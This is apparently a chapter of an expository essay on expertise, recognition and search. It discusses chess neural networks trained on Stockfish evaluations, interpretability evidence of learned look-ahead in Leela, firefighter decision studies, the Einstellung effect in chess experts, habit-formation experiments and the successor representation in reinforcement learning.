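A more drastic way of storing search is to run a search program billions of times, keep only its estimates, and train a neural network to reproduce them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

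The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the system uses the network to rate every legal move and makes the highest-rated one. The system has no program for trying out replies. The network can't have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used to test it were in the training data.

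The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Against other programs, its Lichess rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs are better at exploiting tactical mistakes. A single blunder caused most of the network's losses to programs.

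They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Both normally combine a network with a search program, but they can choose moves using the network's ratings alone.

| Player | Search program during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
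| Leela, rating the result of each move | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, rating the result of each move | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |

In each pair, the player with search is 410 to 480 rating points stronger. With a gap of that size, the player without search should score only 6 to 9 points in every 100 games. So the networks store a great deal of what search can find, but searching during the game still makes the player stronger.

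In tests with a smaller network, the network trained on Stockfish's estimates solved about the same share of puzzles even when Stockfish spent up to ten times as long on each move. The type of training data made more difference. A network trained only on Stockfish's best moves was about 250 points weaker than one trained on the same number of estimates. Like a rule in Soar, the best move alone doesn't record how good the alternatives were.

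The network sometimes drew or even lost games it had been winning. Stockfish can distinguish a forced checkmate in three moves from one in five, but the training data recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore did not learn to prefer the quicker win, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another instead of finishing the game. To deal with this, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Because a search program helped to finish these games, the network might not have reached its rating of 2895 on its own.

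Recognition can also succeed where looking ahead is difficult. In chess, a fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. A search program may follow line after line without finding either a win or a proof that there isn't one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a later network, built for playing strength, that found the only drawing move in one such position and correctly rated the position as a draw.

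### Unusual pieces and altered rules

Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, but most such positions are new instances of familiar types. Ruoss and colleagues also tried a smaller version of their network on Fischer random chess, or Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces' starting positions. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539. The two games have separate ratings on Lichess, so the size of the drop is approximate.

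Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, went much further. They trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position that can arise only when a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested it on those positions and on some that would never occur in a real game. They let the network choose illegal moves to see whether it had learned how the pieces move.

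| Positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish's first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

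The network nearly always moved the pieces legally, even on absurd boards. All its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pieces that were shielding their own king. Its ability to choose good moves declined little in the puzzles, but much more elsewhere. Some of this larger decline comes from the scoring. A puzzle has one good move, whereas a starting position has many, and a player with 15 knights can win in so many ways that choosing differently from Stockfish may not matter.

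Whole games give a fairer comparison. In ordinary chess, the network was rated about 115 points above Stockfish set to skill level 2 of 20. In Chess960, it was about 124 points below the same opponent. Yet on Lichess, where it played people and programs, its ratings for the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the starting pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

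The last test changed the objective. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black can't win by checkmate and has to capture all of White's pieces. The network finished last, behind even the weakest version of the search program. According to the paper's text, it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but the paper's results table, which records no draws, implies 45 wins as Black and 76 for both colours combined.

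Mészáros and colleagues find it striking that the network did better as Black, with a new goal, than as White. But Black also won 61% of the games that the search programs played against each other, so the colour alone could explain the difference. The network did capture pieces as Black, but that is a good habit in ordinary chess as well. Its input did not indicate that the objective had changed, whereas the search program was a special version of Stockfish with Horde's objective built in.

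These results come from a fairly weak network, and a stronger one might adapt better. Still, they suggest that some parts of stored knowledge carry over better than others. A knight moves the same way on any board, so the network could apply that rule to new combinations of pieces. Its ability to pick good moves depended much more on the kinds of position for which Stockfish had supplied the answers.

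### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

So far "search" has meant a separate program that tries out moves, but a network might also learn to do something similar internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network with its search program switched off.

The network processes a position in 15 layers. Each layer has a set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these seemed most likely to need look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something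 about h4 before it chooses the knight move. They tested for this in three ways.

- *Swapping activations.* They changed a detail of the board so that the correct move was no longer good, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original. Doing this for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move sharply, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have taken it only to about 37%.
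- *Cutting connections.* One attention head often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect. Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do from its new square.
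- *Reading out the move.* They trained a small program to predict the third move from the network's activations. It found the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

The third test alone would show only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it. The other two show that disturbing the information changes the move. Together, the three tests make a strong case for look-ahead in these puzzles. They don't show how common look-ahead is in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need it. The effects were also weaker when Black's reply didn't land on the same square as White's first move. The researchers examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't claim to have found search in the sense of comparing alternatives.

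*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the tests to longer lines. Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, counting both players' moves, which seems to be near the network's limit. He also examined 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. When he disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, though it doesn't show how.

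Cruz's results also narrow the original claim. The attention head that stood out in the earlier study matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The network may have several specialised mechanisms for common tactics rather than one general procedure for looking ahead. Researchers have also reported learned planning in networks that play other games, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (Bush et al., 2025; Taufeeque et al., 2026).

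### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network that looks ahead doesn't always act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the same Leela network straight into its output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the finished network chose another. They call these forgotten puzzles. Their figures imply that there were about 450 among the 10,000 puzzles in their general test set.

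They then collected 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles and repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The signs of look-ahead remained but were somewhat weaker. The failure seems to occur in the last layers. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much each layer's choices favoured the player's own safety over attack, and found that this preference grew in the late layers. When they adjusted the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

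An early layer might choose a sacrifice just because it favours checks and captures, without any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues partly address this possibility by cutting the connection that carries information back from the third move. They tested puzzles where they had found signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Without the connection, the correct move stayed first in most of these puzzles but lost first place in 29.9% of them, where look-ahead had made the difference.

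The preference for safety also comes from earlier search. The network learned by imitating the results of a search program, in positions where safe moves were presumably often best. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the correct move, so the network would have had the right answer to imitate if such positions had come up in training. In these unusual positions, a general preference that suited the training games seems to outweigh the network's calculation about the specific position, even though the preference is wrong there.

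### Search done beforehand and search inside the system

A system that appears only to recognise may be relying on the results of earlier search, looking ahead internally, or doing both. The programs in this section differ on each point:

| System | Earlier search | Search program while acting | Look-ahead inside the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soar following a stored rule | Its own | Not needed | No network |
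| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's | Only to finish won games | Not tested |
| Leela's network alone | An earlier version's | No | In at least some positions |
| Leela's full engine | An earlier version's | Yes | In at least some positions |

A network trained on the results of search could learn patterns that go with good moves, or it could learn to do part of the calculation, since both would help it predict the results. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues is similar to Leela's, and so may also look ahead. One hint of this is that, with the number of parameters held constant, versions with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved about half. Extra layers give a network room for more steps of calculation, but they could also help it recognise more complicated patterns.

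The difference matters most in new situations, because look-ahead can use the details of the present position and so handle familiar pieces in a new arrangement. But look-ahead inside a network has a fixed limit. Leela's network passes every position through the same 15 layers, however hard the position is, while a search program can keep searching. With enough search, Leela's full engine solved the forgotten puzzles.

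The speed of a response doesn't show whether it involved look-ahead, and neither does the absence of a search program. Researchers could test for look-ahead in the chess networks by cutting connections and seeing which moves changed. They can't do that to a fire commander, and he couldn't report any look-ahead that happened too fast for him to notice.

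## What experts do when recognition fails

A chess network plays some move in every position, even when the board barely resembles those in its training games. A person can notice before acting that the situation isn't what it seemed, but they won't know from that alone what to do next.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Klein and colleagues describe a captain who led his crew into a house with smoke coming from it but no visible fire. In a back room they saw flames shooting up now and then and turned a hose on them, but the water did little. The room stayed hot. It was also oddly quiet, which he noticed because he always left the ear flaps of his mask open. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, and the real fire turned out to be in the basement.

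The captain attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed a mismatch. In the house fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water followed a familiar pattern, and this fire didn't fit it. "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," the captain said. He could tell that his prototype of a house fire was wrong here, even though he had no other prototype to replace it.

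He also seems to have acted without any search. Getting out is a sound response to almost anything seriously wrong in a burning house, so he didn't need to know the cause or think of alternatives. He may have avoided step 2 of the argument from obstacles, the choice among untried actions, because "leave when you don't understand the fire" can be a stored response.

The story has probably become tidier in the retelling. The captain told it to the interviewers ten years after the event. In the study's main text, the floor fell after the crew had left, but in the longer account in its appendix, the captain was still inside. He had stayed to look for a man his crew said was missing, although he had sent that man out for a break himself. He jumped out of a window as the floor of the next room gave way.

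Klein and colleagues found only three decisions in which a mismatch made an officer reassess the situation. They apparently counted these with the prototype matches, so their figure for recognition includes a few cases in which it failed.

People can also miss a mismatch, or notice it and explain it away. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) looked for the causes of 25 poor decisions. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, and a smaller number of the decisions came from a lack of timely information. In other cases, the decision maker had the information but explained away each warning sign and kept a mistaken view of the situation. Klein gives no numbers for these causes, and warning signs look clearer to someone who already knows the outcome.

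The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of warning signs. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water, but they thought it had too much. They cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and part of the core melted. One operator later told Congress that the instruments could be trusted only in the kinds of accident their designers had anticipated, and that in other accidents they might lead people to wrong conclusions. The crew did consider different procedures, but these were all stored rules, and none of them fitted the accident.

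Unlike the captain, the operators had no safe default. They couldn't leave the reactor, and a shortage of water required the opposite response to an excess, so they needed to diagnose the problem before they could act well.

### A fire that nobody recognised

The firefighters at the pumping station knew from the beginning that they were facing something new. The station sent oil and natural gas from the south to the Midwest and had about 20 tanks. At Christmas 1983, with a wind chill of −40°F, one of the tanks ruptured, and flames rose more than 50 feet. Burning crude oil crossed the highway and engulfed another tank, number 91, which held 96,000 barrels. The site had no hydrants and very little foam. Companies from six small towns had to work out on the spot who would command, and most of the men wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who was in charge.

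Part of the job was familiar. A captain noticed oil creeping along a ditch towards a railway and a chemical plant. He sent for a truckload of salt and gravel, and within an hour of setting out he had the ditch blocked. He also had the police evacuate nearby houses. Problems like these probably account for many of the ten decisions at this fire that Klein and colleagues classed as prototype matches.

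Tank 91 was much harder. The seal around its floating roof had burned away, leaving a ring of fire around the rim, and if the tank burst, the fire could spread across the field. The officers spent hours discussing what to do. Firefighters usually attack the seat of a fire, but the officers had nowhere near enough foam and water for that. They decided to let the first tanks burn and to stop the fire at the highway by putting out tank 91. Sending men up a tank's ladder had worked at earlier rim fires, but the officers thought it too dangerous here. They could have driven the ladder truck close to the tank, but it might have broken an axle on the rough ground or been trapped there if the tank boiled over.

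In the end, two men in the bucket of the ladder truck sprayed foam from the highway. It didn't reach the far side of the rim, and the wind broke it up. When the first fire began to boil, the officers feared that a tank was about to burst and called a retreat, but the tank never burst.

Their next idea was a steel pipe that would hook over the side of the tank and pour foam onto the rim. Machine shops made the pipes in about two hours, but the foam burned off. Then the firefighters collected foam from other places, but some kinds couldn't be used together and the water didn't arrive fast enough. Specialists from an oil company climbed the tank after all, despite the chiefs' warnings. Their truck needed fuel, the pumper wouldn't connect to it properly, and then it froze. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said of the days before they found help.

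Two men from another company arrived at four one morning. According to the officers, they knew exactly what to do, where to get the equipment and how to run the operation. The captain who had blocked the ditch said they put out the fire on tank 91, apparently by climbing it. Putting out the other fires took several more days, much more foam, and a 3,700-foot relay to bring water from a pond.

Officers compared or constructed options at 12 of the 22 decision points in this fire, but at 17 of the 134 in all the other incidents. Nine of the 22 decisions took more than five minutes, while none of the other 134 did.

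The argument from obstacles describes this part of the fire well. When the officers had no stored response, they named targets, thought of actions, and judged the actions by their expected results. Their values also affected the choice, since they weren't willing to risk men's lives for several million dollars' worth of oil. The captain recalled two tank fires, years earlier, that people had left to burn because oil was cheap then.

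But the search mostly failed, even though the officers had options. They had even considered climbing the tank, and rejected it. They couldn't predict how foam would hold on a hot rim in that wind, or whether the tank would burst under the men. Klein and colleagues say that the fire reduced the chiefs to "the level of novices". This is a slight exaggeration, since a novice might not have thought of blocking the ditch, but it describes their position at tank 91 well enough. To test an action by imagining it, a person has to know how the world will respond, and that knowledge comes from experience too. A situation that fits no known type can therefore leave someone without a stored response and without the knowledge needed to search well for a new one.

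It's harder to say how much of the eventual success was due to recognition. Nobody interviewed the two consultants, so we don't know whether they recognised the situation or worked it out quickly. They also ended up with better supplies than the people who had failed before them. The oil company's specialists came as experts too, but their attempt to climb the tank failed, partly because they had neglected to fill up a truck.

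### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Unlike the chiefs at the pumping station, who knew they had no solution, experts sometimes have one that stops them from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) starts from an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, in which he gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles with the same long solution, more than 80% of people kept using it on two puzzles that also had a much shorter one. When they then got a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't had the practice. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set.

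Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They used a position with two ways to win. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that all young players learn. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A second experiment used four tactical problems with the same design, but asked for the best move rather than the shortest win.

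Weaker players saw only the versions without the familiar solution. This let Bilalić and colleagues express the cost of the familiar solution as a loss of skill:

| Players | Familiar solution available | Found the three-move win | Found the best move in the tactical problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Masters (with grandmasters in the tactical problems) | Yes | 50% | 92% |
| Class A players | No | 63% | 91% |
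| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Class B players | No | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class C players (average) | No | 0% | 47% |

In each pair, the experts were about three standard deviations better than the players below them, so the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game. Yet the two groups did about equally well when the familiar solution was on the board. All the experts who had missed the better solution found it once the familiar one was removed, so they had the knowledge they needed.

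The effect got weaker as skill increased. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, but there may have been only a few of them, and a curve fitted to all the experts' results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding it. Twelve other experts, after seeing both solutions, guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the three-move win, but none had.

The players still searched rather than relying on habit alone. They had an explicit goal, and all of them kept looking for a shorter solution after noticing the smothered mate, though typically for only seven to ten seconds. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded.

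The players' eye movements suggest why they went wrong. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that the first idea drew players' attention towards information that fitted it and away from information that didn't, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. A person can thus have the right goal and search for a way to reach it, but look mainly at what fits the idea they first recognised. The same bias helps experts respond quickly in familiar situations, which is presumably why they put up with it.

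A familiar idea can mislead people only so far. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) included problems in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. The smothered mate is more likely to mislead because it works, so players have less reason to look for a better move. The captain in the burning house was lucky, in a way, that his water had so little effect, because that gave him a reason to reconsider.

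In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues studied a mistake more like the one at Three Mile Island, where people kept applying what they knew about one type of situation to another that only looked like it. Twelve specialists in one chess opening saw three positions. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, they all knew that one detail ruled it out. The third position still had that detail, but other changes made the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found that it worked. Most of the others mentioned the plan but dismissed it.

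Chess masters have met both kinds of solution before, so these experiments test competition between known responses rather than responses to new problems. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a study in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted experts more than novices, although the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues don't accept this as evidence that experts are inflexible, because bridge with new rules is a new game and nobody is an expert in it. Their objection is fair if the question is how experts perform in their own field, but the argument from obstacles is about competence in new domains, so the newness of the game is a reason to take the study seriously. The study suggests that old skill still helps when the rules change, but that the person has to overcome part of it.

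Firefighters can make a similar mistake. In a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner, which Bilalić and colleagues also discuss, bush fire experts made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread depending on the context of the problem. One senior expert resolved a contradictory problem that had confused all the others.

### What carries over to an unfamiliar problem

In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, Schraagen (1990) studied what experts can still use when they know too little. Psychologists had to design a study in a branch of psychology that most of them had never worked in, thinking aloud as they did so. In the problem, a cola manufacturer has received complaints about the taste of his drink and wants to know exactly what people taste when they drink it. A chess position with a hidden solution instead tests whether experts can set aside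 what they know.

The *domain experts* had at least ten years' experience of designing experiments on the senses. The *design experts* had as much experience, but in other areas. Graduate students (the intermediates) and undergraduates (the beginners) provided a comparison. Schraagen counted how often people imagined running their experiment and broke off because they had noticed a problem:

| Average per person | Beginners | Intermediates | Design experts | Domain experts |
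| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Solutions proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Times they imagined the experiment and found a problem | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Parts of the plan they came back to and refined | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The domain experts and the beginners had the same low scores for mental simulation, for opposite reasons. The domain experts already knew the standard experiments and their precautions, so they had little to test. The beginners didn't know enough to see what could go wrong. The design experts had to run the experiment in their heads, and while doing so they kept returning to their plans to add detail, much as de Groot's chess players kept returning to a favourite move. Something similar happened at the pumping station, but the design experts worked alone and nobody was in danger. The size of the group therefore can't be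 the only reason for the return to search at the pumping station.

One design expert imagined giving a person two drinks in a row and realised that the first taste might affect the second. He knew from experiments in general that the measuring instrument, here the taster, mustn't change during the test. He thought that perhaps people should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between. He had found the flaw in his plan by searching, but he didn't choose a solution because he wasn't an expert in that area.

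The design experts also saw past the surface of the problem. One had recently studied how drivers perceive highways and used the same technique for colas, comparing many drinks to work out the dimensions on which people distinguish them. Many beginners were instead reminded of the "Pepsi challenge", a television advertisement about which cola people prefer. This was misleading because the manufacturer wanted to know what people taste. Two of the domain experts asked whether the complaints were even about taste, since the bottles might have changed or the drink might have become too expensive.

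In the journal version of the study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), Schraagen concluded that experts facing a new problem keep the form of their reasoning, but its content suffers. The design experts' solutions were considerably worse than the domain experts'. In the earlier report, both expert groups moved between the steps of the task in a sensible order, while the beginners' jumps looked close to random.

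Schraagen studied only three design experts, three intermediates and four domain experts, and sorted their statements into categories without a second person to check. The intermediates imagined their experiments about as often as people with ten years' more practice, which doesn't fit a simple account of expertise. The design experts seem to have gained a better idea of what kind of problem they were facing, rather than a greater tendency to think ahead.

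Some kinds of experience carry over to new problems better than others. Psychologists distinguish *routine expertise*, which is speed and accuracy on the usual problems, from *adaptive expertise*, which also helps with new kinds of problems. Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski compared the two in *Adaptive expertise* (2002), using restaurant problems that were new to all participants. Business consultants who hadn't worked in restaurants did better than people who ran them. The consultants reasoned more about why a measure would or wouldn't work, and Barnett and Koslowski thought this came from the variety of businesses the consultants had dealt with. Another explanation is that consultants are used to analysing cases on paper. Still, varied experience would plausibly help, because someone who has solved similar problems in different settings has had a chance to learn what matters in all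 of them.

### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

One of the best-known improvisations by an expert took place in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Wagner Dodge was the foreman of a crew of smokejumpers, who parachute in to fight remote forest fires. The fire crossed the gulch below them and came up the grassy slope faster than they could run. Dodge stopped, lit the grass in front of him, and lay down in the burned patch while the main fire passed around him. He called to his men to join him, but none did. Of the 16 men in the gulch, 13 died. Dodge survived, as did two men who got over the ridge in time.

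Dodge told the Forest Service's board of review that, as far as he knew, nobody had taught him to light such a fire, and that it had seemed the logical thing to do. This looks like means-ends analysis. Firefighters knew that burned ground was safe because the fire had nothing left to feed on. Dodge had none within reach, so he made some. But he may never have gone through those steps. His explanation was brief and came afterwards, so it fits just as well with an idea that came to him all at once. The method was new to him and his crew, but people on the Great Plains had long burned grass to escape prairie fires.

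Lighting another fire in front of the one they were fleeing must have looked mad to his men. They had no prototype that included it and no time to work out why it would help.

Dodge's escape resembles the car rescue in the 1988 study, in which the lieutenant lifted an injured driver out through the roof. In both cases the usual response was unavailable or plainly unsuitable, so the men were less likely to fixate on it. Each used a familiar fact, that fire needs fuel or that a roof with broken supports will come off, in a way that was new to him. There were also few steps between the action and the result, so each man could think them through in a few seconds. At tank 91, a plan depended on the foam, the wind, the heat, the water supply and several crews, and a problem with any one of them could ruin it. The successes look like new combinations of things people already knew. It's much harder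 to find a clear success by people who had no relevant knowledge to combine.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People know why Dodge lit his fire because he lived to explain it. If it had failed, people might remember it as a blunder, and some of the men who died may have had ideas too. Reporters and psychologists remember the pilot who landed on the river, but they rarely hear the reasoning of one who tried something equally original and crashed. Klein and colleagues could interview only officers who had survived their fires, and they marked the outcome as disappointing in only five of the 32 incidents.

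To measure how often experts succeed in such situations, a researcher would have to collect cases without knowing how they ended, then count how many succeeded. The 1988 study didn't do this. It did record some improvised actions that failed, such as the ladder belt at the overpass and the steel pipes at tank 91, which make the experts' record look less impressive.

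## How to tell whether a goal is represented

To find out whether an aim controls an action, a researcher has to change the aim, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes before the person can learn a new response. Wagner Dodge wanted to survive, and the lieutenant at the overpass wanted to get a woman down unhurt. Both acted as though they had those aims in mind, but neither man's aim changed, so their cases can't provide this test. The captain's goal did change in the apartment fire, but so did the flames in front of him. Since 1981, psychologists have been able to change a rat's goal while keeping its surroundings the same.

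### Making a reward worthless

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever for food pellets. It seems to press in order to get the food, but it may only have acquired a reflex. In that case past pellets have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the rat's present interest in food plays no part. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test that distinguishes these possibilities. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it usually goes:

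1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

In the third step, pressing the lever must not produce any food. If pellets still came, the rat could press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and gradually stop. Even a reflex might weaken in this way. Pressing also fades when no food arrives, so the experimenter compares it with pressing that used to produce a food the rat still likes. A rat that presses less for the food it now dislikes must know that pressing produces that food and take into account how much it wants it now.

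After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food. Psychologists call this *goal-directed* behaviour, and it meets the definition of a represented end. After extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a *habit*. An observer who only watched the rats during training couldn't tell the two apart. Rasmussen made a similar distinction between action controlled by a goal and action merely oriented towards one, but he had no way to test it on his operators.

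If extensive training affects people the way it affects rats, an expert's responses might no longer depend on what he wants. This could be true of a fire officer who has been to hundreds of house fires.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

The evidence that practice turns people's actions into habits is mixed. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, some people for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People in the three-day group were more likely to keep pressing for that snack. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the field nine years later, they knew of no other published experiment that had produced habits in people through extensive practice.

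They had tried to do it themselves five times, with 304 participants in all:

| Participants | Task | Least and most practice | How the outcome lost its value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 and 33 trials per signal | The researchers disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4 and 96 trials per signal | They removed one earpiece |
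| 43 | Press a key to win imaginary coins | 32 and 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or corn chips | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 16 and 96 blocks of trials | The same |

None of the experiments showed that more practice made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, people responded 74% less on average to the signal that had become harmless, but only 2% less to the one that was still dangerous. In the noise experiment, people who had practised 48 times per signal seemed less flexible than those who had practised four times, as expected, but people who had practised 96 times didn't.

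This could mean that goals control human action more firmly than they control a rat's. But three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with a career. Also, someone who watches a researcher disconnect an electrode can work out what to do next, and de Wit and colleagues suspect that such obvious changes prompt people to control their actions deliberately. A commander too busy to think about his aims might rely more on habit.

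Later researchers had more success inducing habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people played a game on a phone app in their everyday surroundings, and longer training made them less sensitive to a change in the outcome. But the people who were most engaged, and therefore practiced the most, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after only about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one version of the experiment and 30% in another. People evidently can form habits in this sense, but the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether they have. An expert's years of experience therefore don't show whether a particular response is a habit.

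Knowing that a goal has changed isn't always enough to change the action. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment where people tried to stop responding for outcomes that had lost their value. Those who planned around the cue ("if I see stimulus X, I will press Y") made fewer mistakes than those who planned around the outcome ("I will not press for outcome X"). Fire officers might likewise do better with a new rule for a particular kind of scene than with a reminder of what they're trying to save.

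### Two doors and three ways of choosing

Someone who passes the outcome-change test represents a goal, but the test doesn't show how they use it. Researchers traditionally took passing as a sign of planning, but reinforcement learning theory, which describes how agents can learn from rewards, includes another way to pass.

Suppose a woman stands in front of two doors. The left door leads down a corridor to a room with cake, and the right door leads down another corridor to a room with soup. Cake is worth 10 to her and soup 5. A reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with every step she has to wait, and both rooms are two steps away. The left door is therefore worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the right door 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

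She could choose between them in three ways.

- *A stored value for each action.* She has used both doors often and remembers only how good each one has been, 8.1 and 4.05. She takes the one with the higher number.
- *Planning with a model.* She knows where each door and each corridor leads. She follows both routes in her mind, works out what she would get at the end, and chooses the better one. This is search.
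- *The successor representation.* She remembers which places she usually gets to from each door and how soon. She multiplies this by what those places are worth to her now.

In the third method, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, the value of being in a place *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over every place *s*′ she might reach. *R*(*s*′) is the present reward at *s*′, and *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of times she can expect to be at *s*′ after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. Here *M* is 0.81 for the left door and the cake room, 0.81 for the right door and the soup room, and 0 for the other two pairs.

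*Reward Bases* includes a short derivation of the formula. The total value is the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, two steps later, and so on. If *T* holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place, and γ is the discount (0.9 in the example), then

*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*R* = *MR*

The identity matrix *I* stands for where she is at the start. The brackets describe only how she moves, so if what she wants changes, she can keep the same *M* and multiply it by the new rewards.

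Suppose she eats so much cake at a party that it becomes worthless to her. Her stored value for the left door is still 8.1, so if she uses the first method, she goes left. If she plans, she sees that the left door leads to something she doesn't want, and goes right. If she uses the third method, the left door is now worth 0.81 × 0 = 0 and the right door 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so she also goes right, without imagining either corridor.

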